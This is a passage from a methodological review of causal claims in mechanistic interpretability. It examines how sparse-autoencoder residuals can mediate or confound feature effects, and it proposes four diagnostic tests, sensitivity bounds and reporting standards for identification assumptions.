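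In the most affected models, the features that appeared most important were less reproducible than features chosen at random. An average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another dictionary, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

The cause is a single direction that accounts for most of the variance in the activations. One feature that points along this direction can represent it, but so can several features that point partly along it, if their perpendicular components cancel. For example, the vector (1, 0) equals 0.625 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.625 × (0.8, −0.6). A dictionary that contains only (1, 0) can therefore reconstruct the vector perfectly, and so can one that contains only (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6).

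Removing a feature, however, has quite different effects in the two dictionaries. If layer 1 of the example network is (1, 0), setting the coefficient to zero in the one-direction dictionary changes y1 from 1 to 0 and leaves y2 at 0. In the two-direction dictionary, setting the first coefficient to zero leaves (0.5, −0.375), so y1 falls to 0.125 and y2 falls to −0.375. y2 changes only because nothing cancels the other feature anymore. Delisle and Tan found the same pattern in real models. When they removed only the part of a feature outside the dominant direction, they reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing the whole feature.

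Holding all else fixed is a problem even when the residual is zero, because the result of removing a feature depends on which other features the dictionary uses to represent the same activation.

Whether the residual counts as small also depends on what we compare it with. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the variance. A researcher who knew only that figure might reasonably decide that the residual was too small to need a node, without knowing how much the dictionaries missed outside the dominant direction.

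Better training solves part of the problem. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training each dictionary and added it back to the reconstruction afterward. In the affected models, the proportion of the top 50 features with a match rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent. But across whole dictionaries the proportion stayed at 44–68 percent, so many features still depend on the random starting point of the training run.

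### Which conclusions depend on the definitions

A claim about the effect of a feature "with all else fixed" is incomplete unless it specifies the feature's direction and what happens to the residual and the other features. Without these details, two researchers could correctly measure different effects for the same feature, even if they agree on its coefficient for every input. Adding them makes it a claim about moving an activation from one point to another, which anyone can check.

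Comparisons between graphs from different dictionaries are also doubtful. Even if the network and the prompt are the same, the error nodes at layer 10 in two such graphs are different variables. A smaller error node may mean that the second dictionary captures something new, or only that it divides the same activation differently. The number of features on a path also does not show how many steps the network takes, since one dictionary may use two features where another uses one.

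Whether the residual confounds a particular feature likewise depends on both the network and the dictionary. In the example network, the confounding of a and y2 disappears if a has the direction (1, 0.5). The confounding is still real for a dictionary that uses (1, 0), because it correctly explains why observation and patching disagree.

Other conclusions do not depend on the dictionary. Changing u has the same effect on y1 in both drawings, and replacing one specified activation with another also has the same effect in both. If a graph without residuals predicts the wrong output for a specified change to an activation, the prediction is wrong whether we call the residual a cause or a leftover.

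No choice of direction for a can remove the correlation between y1 and y2 that remains once a is fixed, because that correlation comes from v. To account for it, a graph needs another variable that carries information about v. This variable could be a new feature, the residual or the input itself.

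## How can an experiment show which role the residual plays, and what should be reported?

The three readings of the residual predict different results in four tests. Each test uses operations that interpretability researchers already perform, such as patching and encoding.

| Test | If the residual is a mediator | If it is a hidden common cause | If it is part of how the features are defined |
|---|---|---|---|
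| 1. Change an upstream feature | It moves and passes on part of the effect | It also varies when upstream features stay fixed | How far it moves depends on the dictionary |
| 2. Swap in another input's residual | At least one later feature moves | Two or more later features move together | Another dictionary would describe the swap as a change in features |
| 3. Edit a feature and encode again | The encoder returns the values set | The encoder returns the values set | Other features or the residual change too |
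| 4. Use a second dictionary | Part of the upstream effect still bypasses the features | Later features stay correlated when the features are fixed | Edges and confounding appear or disappear |

### Test 1: change an upstream feature

The researcher changes one upstream feature, recomputes everything after it, and subtracts the old residual from the new one. In a second run, the researcher makes the same change but holds the residual at its old value. The difference between the two runs is the part of the effect that passes through the residual.

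In the example network, u can stand in for an upstream feature. With v = 1, raising u from 1 to 2 raises r from 1.5 to 2 and y2 by 0.5. Holding r at 1.5 while raising u leaves y2 unchanged, so the whole effect of u on y2 goes through the residual. If c were 0, r would not depend on u.

Graphs whose error nodes have no inputs, such as those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, assume that this movement is zero.

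The result depends on the dictionary. If a has the direction (1, 0.5), the residual is v, and raising u does not change it. An unchanged residual may therefore mean only that the response is included in a feature's direction.

Residuals can also change because the encoder switches which features are active. In Li's public TopK dictionaries, zeroing a feature usually changed which later features were active, but multiplying its coefficient by 0.9 did so in only 19 to 25 percent of cases. Running test 1 with both large and small edits can help distinguish switching from a smooth response. As the edit gets smaller, a smooth response shrinks with it, while switches become rarer but still cause jumps of about the same size.

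### Test 2: swap in another input's residual

The researcher keeps the features from one input, replaces the residual with the one from a donor input, and runs the later layers. After repeating this with many donors, the researcher checks which later features changed and whether their changes are correlated.

When the input is u = 1, v = 1 and the donor is u = 1, v = 2, the swap raises r from 1.5 to 2.5, and y1 and y2 both rise by 1. With every donor, both outputs change by exactly as much as r does, so the residual is a common cause of y1 and y2. In a real network, features that respond to different parts of the residual might not move together.

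The same residual also passed test 1, because it responds to u. The two results are consistent, since the residual both mediates the effect of u and is a common cause of y1 and y2. A researcher should therefore state its role for particular variables, not for the layer as a whole.

The main weakness of a swap is that it may create an activation the network never produces. Suppose v is always 0, so that layer 1 always lies on the line (u, 0.5u), and layer 2 has a feature q = max(0, |r − 0.5a| − 1), which is 0 on every real input. Putting the residual from u = −3 into the run with u = 1 gives the activation (1, −1.5) and raises q to 1. The researcher would see the residual have an effect on q that never occurs in normal operation.

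*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that this problem is hard to avoid. If natural activations fill a disk, combining one coordinate from each of two activations can give a point 1.41 times the disk's radius from its center. The paper proves that for almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates, enough patches of this kind will produce activations outside the natural region. It also measures how activations depart from that region under three common methods, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions.

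Leaving the natural region is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers, but not if it activates a normally dormant pathway, as with q. Grant and colleagues add that the harm depends on the claim being made. The swap correctly shows how the network responds to (1, −1.5), but it is poor evidence about how the network processes real inputs.

Donors with nearly the same features as the original input reduce the risk. In the example network, a donor with the same u differs only in v, so the swap yields the donor's own activation. If v is constant, matched donors have identical residuals and the swap changes nothing. This still shows that the residual has no variation of its own once the features are fixed.

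### Test 3: edit a feature and encode again

The researcher edits a feature in the usual way, by multiplying its direction by the change in its coefficient and adding the result to the activation x. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) describes the same kind of edit for models that control robots. In Test 3, the researcher also encodes the edited activation and compares the resulting coefficients and residual with the intended ones.

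We can predict part of the result for a typical encoder, in which each feature j has a vector e_j and a score equal to e_j · x plus a constant. Raising the coefficient of feature i by 1 raises the score of feature j by e_j · d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i. The edit reads back correctly if e_i · d_i = 1 and the other features' scores do not change enough to alter their coefficients.

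The example network passes test 3, because setting a to 2 on the input u = v = 1 gives layer 1 the value (2, 1.5), and the encoder returns a = 2 and r = 1.5. But it would also pass if a had the direction (1, 0.5) or (1, 1), even though the effect of a on y2 is different for each direction. Passing therefore shows that an edit is consistent with the dictionary, but not that the dictionary has the right direction.

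Failing the test shows only that "we changed this feature and nothing else" is a poor description of the edit, as in the earlier example of the halved coefficient. The edit may still have affected the network.

Errors in the edit can also be mistaken for findings. Bal matched learned directions to true features without regard to sign, then always increased the matched coefficient. One direction pointed the opposite way from its feature, so increasing its coefficient pushed the output into a range that the model clips to zero, and the measured effect was exactly 0.

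### Test 4: use a second dictionary

The researcher trains another dictionary from a different random starting point, rebuilds the graph and compares the edges. In the example network, a second dictionary might assign the direction (1, 0.5) to a. The edge from a to y1 would remain but have a larger weight, an edge from a to y2 would appear, and v would still make y1 and y2 vary together when a is fixed.

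Comparing edges requires matching features, which is harder for large dictionaries. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) found matches across training runs for 91.8 percent of features in dictionaries with 512 directions, but only 54.5 percent in dictionaries with 32,768. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports 93.3 percent for a dictionary with 15. Transcoder features are also hard to match. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), only about 22,000 of one transcoder's million features recurred in a second run. In most of the transcoders tested, more than half of the recurring features were individual neurons. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) trained 21 dictionaries for each layer of GPT-2 and found that stable features were more common in later layers.

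An edge may survive even if its features have no exact match in another dictionary. Li trained dictionaries from six random starting points and rewrote each feature of one as a combination of a few features of another. This recovered 57 percent of the graph, measured by squared edge weights, compared with 22 percent when each feature could match only one other.

Li then looked only at edges between features that were active in the first dictionary. The second dictionary's full graph recovered 85 percent of these edges, but its graph restricted to active features recovered 47 percent. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to the cutoff made up 73 percent of the loss, while adding back a random tenth made up 11 percent. Many edges that seem to vanish in a second dictionary have therefore moved to features that just missed being active.

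The test also needs a baseline, because graphs vary even when the dictionary stays the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) drew two samples of example prompts for Gemma 2 2B and compared the resulting circuits. Of the edges found in either circuit, 77 percent appeared in both on a toxicity task and 58 percent on a sycophancy task. If switching dictionaries preserves 60 percent of edges, the switch may therefore change the graph no more than a new sample of prompts would.

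An edge that persists across two dictionaries doesn't prove that either is complete. Both dictionaries in the example network agree on the edge from a to y1 because both omit v. Two dictionaries trained on the same text with the same objective may well miss the same things.

### How strong would the residual have to be?

Running all four tests on every edge would take a lot of computation. A sensitivity analysis would take less, and it estimates how strong the residual's influence would have to be to overturn a given edge. Epidemiologists use this method when they suspect an unmeasured common cause.

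By the earlier formula, the bias in a regression slope is γδ, where γ is the residual's effect on the outcome and δ is the slope of the residual on the feature. If the observed slope is b, the feature's true effect is zero when γδ = b. In the example network, δ is 0.5. The slope of y1 on a is 1.5, so γ would have to be 3 for the residual to account for all of it. Patching r shows that γ is 1, so the edge from a to y1 remains. The slope of y2 on a is 0.5, which a γ of 1 fully accounts for, so the edge from a to y2 is removed.

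If δ is unknown, we can still bound the bias. Let s be the residual's contribution to the outcome, which is γr here and a weighted sum of coordinates when the residual is a vector. The bias equals

ρ · sd(s) / sd(a),

where ρ is the correlation between s and a, and sd is the standard deviation. Since ρ cannot exceed 1, the bias is at most sd(s) / sd(a), or 1.12 in the example network. The true effect of a on y1 is therefore at least 1.5 − 1.12 = 0.38, however the residual and the feature are related. For y2, the bound leaves even the sign of the effect open.

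Variance explained provides no such bound. If the second coordinate of layer 1 were ten times smaller and layer 2 multiplied it by ten, the residual's share of the variance would fall from 56 percent to 1.2 percent, but y1, y2 and the biases would not change. The relevant quantity is the variance of the residual's contribution to the outcome.

The same reasoning applies to predictions from a graph that holds the residual fixed. Suppose the graph gives an upstream feature an effect of β, and raising that feature by 1 changes the residual by m. The total effect is then β + γm, where test 1 measures m and test 2 measures γ. For u and y1 in the example network, β = γ = 1 and m = c, so the two routes cancel when c = −1.

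These formulas assume linearity. In a real network, γ varies from input to input, and a researcher has to estimate it from patches or gradients. Observations alone may not determine γ, because the limit Guo and colleagues proved for edits outside the natural range of variation holds even if we assume the network responds smoothly.

### The audit of identification assumptions

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for the evidence to determine a causal conclusion. Economists normally state these assumptions when they make causal claims. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that interpretability researchers should do the same, and they audited published papers to see how many already do.

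One coder first examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction, patching and probing. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. The other four stated none. In five papers, the researchers used a measure such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating its assumptions, and in three more they partly did so. The coder classed the discussion of assumptions in Dunefsky and colleagues' transcoder paper, one of the ten, as partial.

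Two coders then independently classified 30 papers and again found no dedicated section in any of them. They judged that 19 to 26 of the papers used a validation measure in place of an assumption, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements.

The second result is much weaker than it sounds because the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. An abstract doesn't contain a section on assumptions, so a count of zero was almost inevitable. The coders also agreed in only 57 percent of cases on how well a paper disclosed its assumptions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.26, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately and do not present them as representative. The first audit is better evidence because it included a search of the main text, but it is small and relies on one person's judgment.

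The list of assumptions may be more useful than the counts. For sparse autoencoders, the list includes "feature completeness", the assumption that the dictionary captures every causally relevant feature. A graph without error nodes depends on this assumption. Test 2 refutes it if swapping the residual for one from a matched donor changes the outcome, because the features are then missing something causally relevant.

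Lin and Liu propose that researchers say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one, and explain what changes if they fail. For the example network, a researcher might write: "We assumed that nothing outside a affects both y1 and y2. Swapping the residual changes both, so this assumption fails. We therefore claim only the effect of patching a along (1, 0)."

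### Matching claims to evidence

Joshi and colleagues examine how claims are worded. They distinguish evidence about association, about the effects of interventions, and about counterfactuals (what would have happened on a particular input under a different condition). In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, they found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results. For instance, a paper may use "encodes" to report a successful probe, but readers may take it to mean that the model uses the information.

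Counterfactuals are easier to test in a network than in most sciences because a researcher can rerun the same input with one specified change. The researcher must still say what happens to the residual, as with any claim about a feature's effect.

Other researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that the circuit a researcher finds depends on the sampled inputs and the selection procedure as well as on the model, yet researchers seldom report the resulting uncertainty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating the question, the explanations considered and the error of the best one. If several explanations fit equally well, the researcher should report all of them. On this view, the researcher should report that the effect of a on y2 in the example network ranges from 0 to 1 across the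 three directions considered earlier, unless there is a reason to prefer one.

The same work recommends comparing the results with those from networks with random weights. This matters for test 2 because swapping residuals will change later features in almost any network. With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05.

Asiaee shows how to attach a confidence interval to an intervention score. The researcher first states which inputs and interventions the average covers, because changing the mix of interventions changes the quantity being estimated. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard bound shows that 738 runs are enough to estimate the average to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee holds only if the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the results along the way and stops when they look good needs a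 wider interval, which Asiaee also provides.

### Is validation by intervention enough?

Some researchers think these demands focus on the wrong question. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and others argued in 2025 that interpretability researchers should choose measurable tasks connected to a real goal and judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. If editing a feature reliably prevents a harmful output, it may not matter whether the feature is the unique cause. Lin and Liu accept part of this argument, since their proposal applies only to papers that make causal claims.

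Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative about new situations only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail elsewhere. There is evidence that interventions often fail to rule out such explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. In a network that computed "exclusive or" with two hidden layers of three neurons each, many different circuits reproduced the output perfectly. Two different algorithms also passed every test in which the researchers swapped internal values between inputs. Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation must be unique, since one that isn't may still be good enough for prediction and control.

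*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) makes the best case for relying on interventions. Its method starts with a set of causal models that all fit the observations, runs an intervention on which they disagree, and discards those that predict the wrong result. It repeats this until the remaining models agree on the result of every allowed intervention. If the true model was in the original set, these shared predictions are correct, even for interventions that were never run. For networks that classify colored digits, the method needed an average of 13.6 interventions per image.

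The guarantee fails if the true model was never in the candidate set. Khanzadeh and colleagues built cases in which the network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. The surviving models could then agree and still be wrong, with no sign of a problem. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69 percent of these false guarantees.

A residual can create the same kind of bypass. If every candidate graph contains only features, none includes the route from u through r to y2, and interventions on features alone may never reveal it. Those interventions are enough to support the claim that patching a along (1, 0) raises y1 by 1. Supporting the claim that the features account for y1 and y2 also requires intervening on variables missing from the graph, such as by swapping the residual or changing u.
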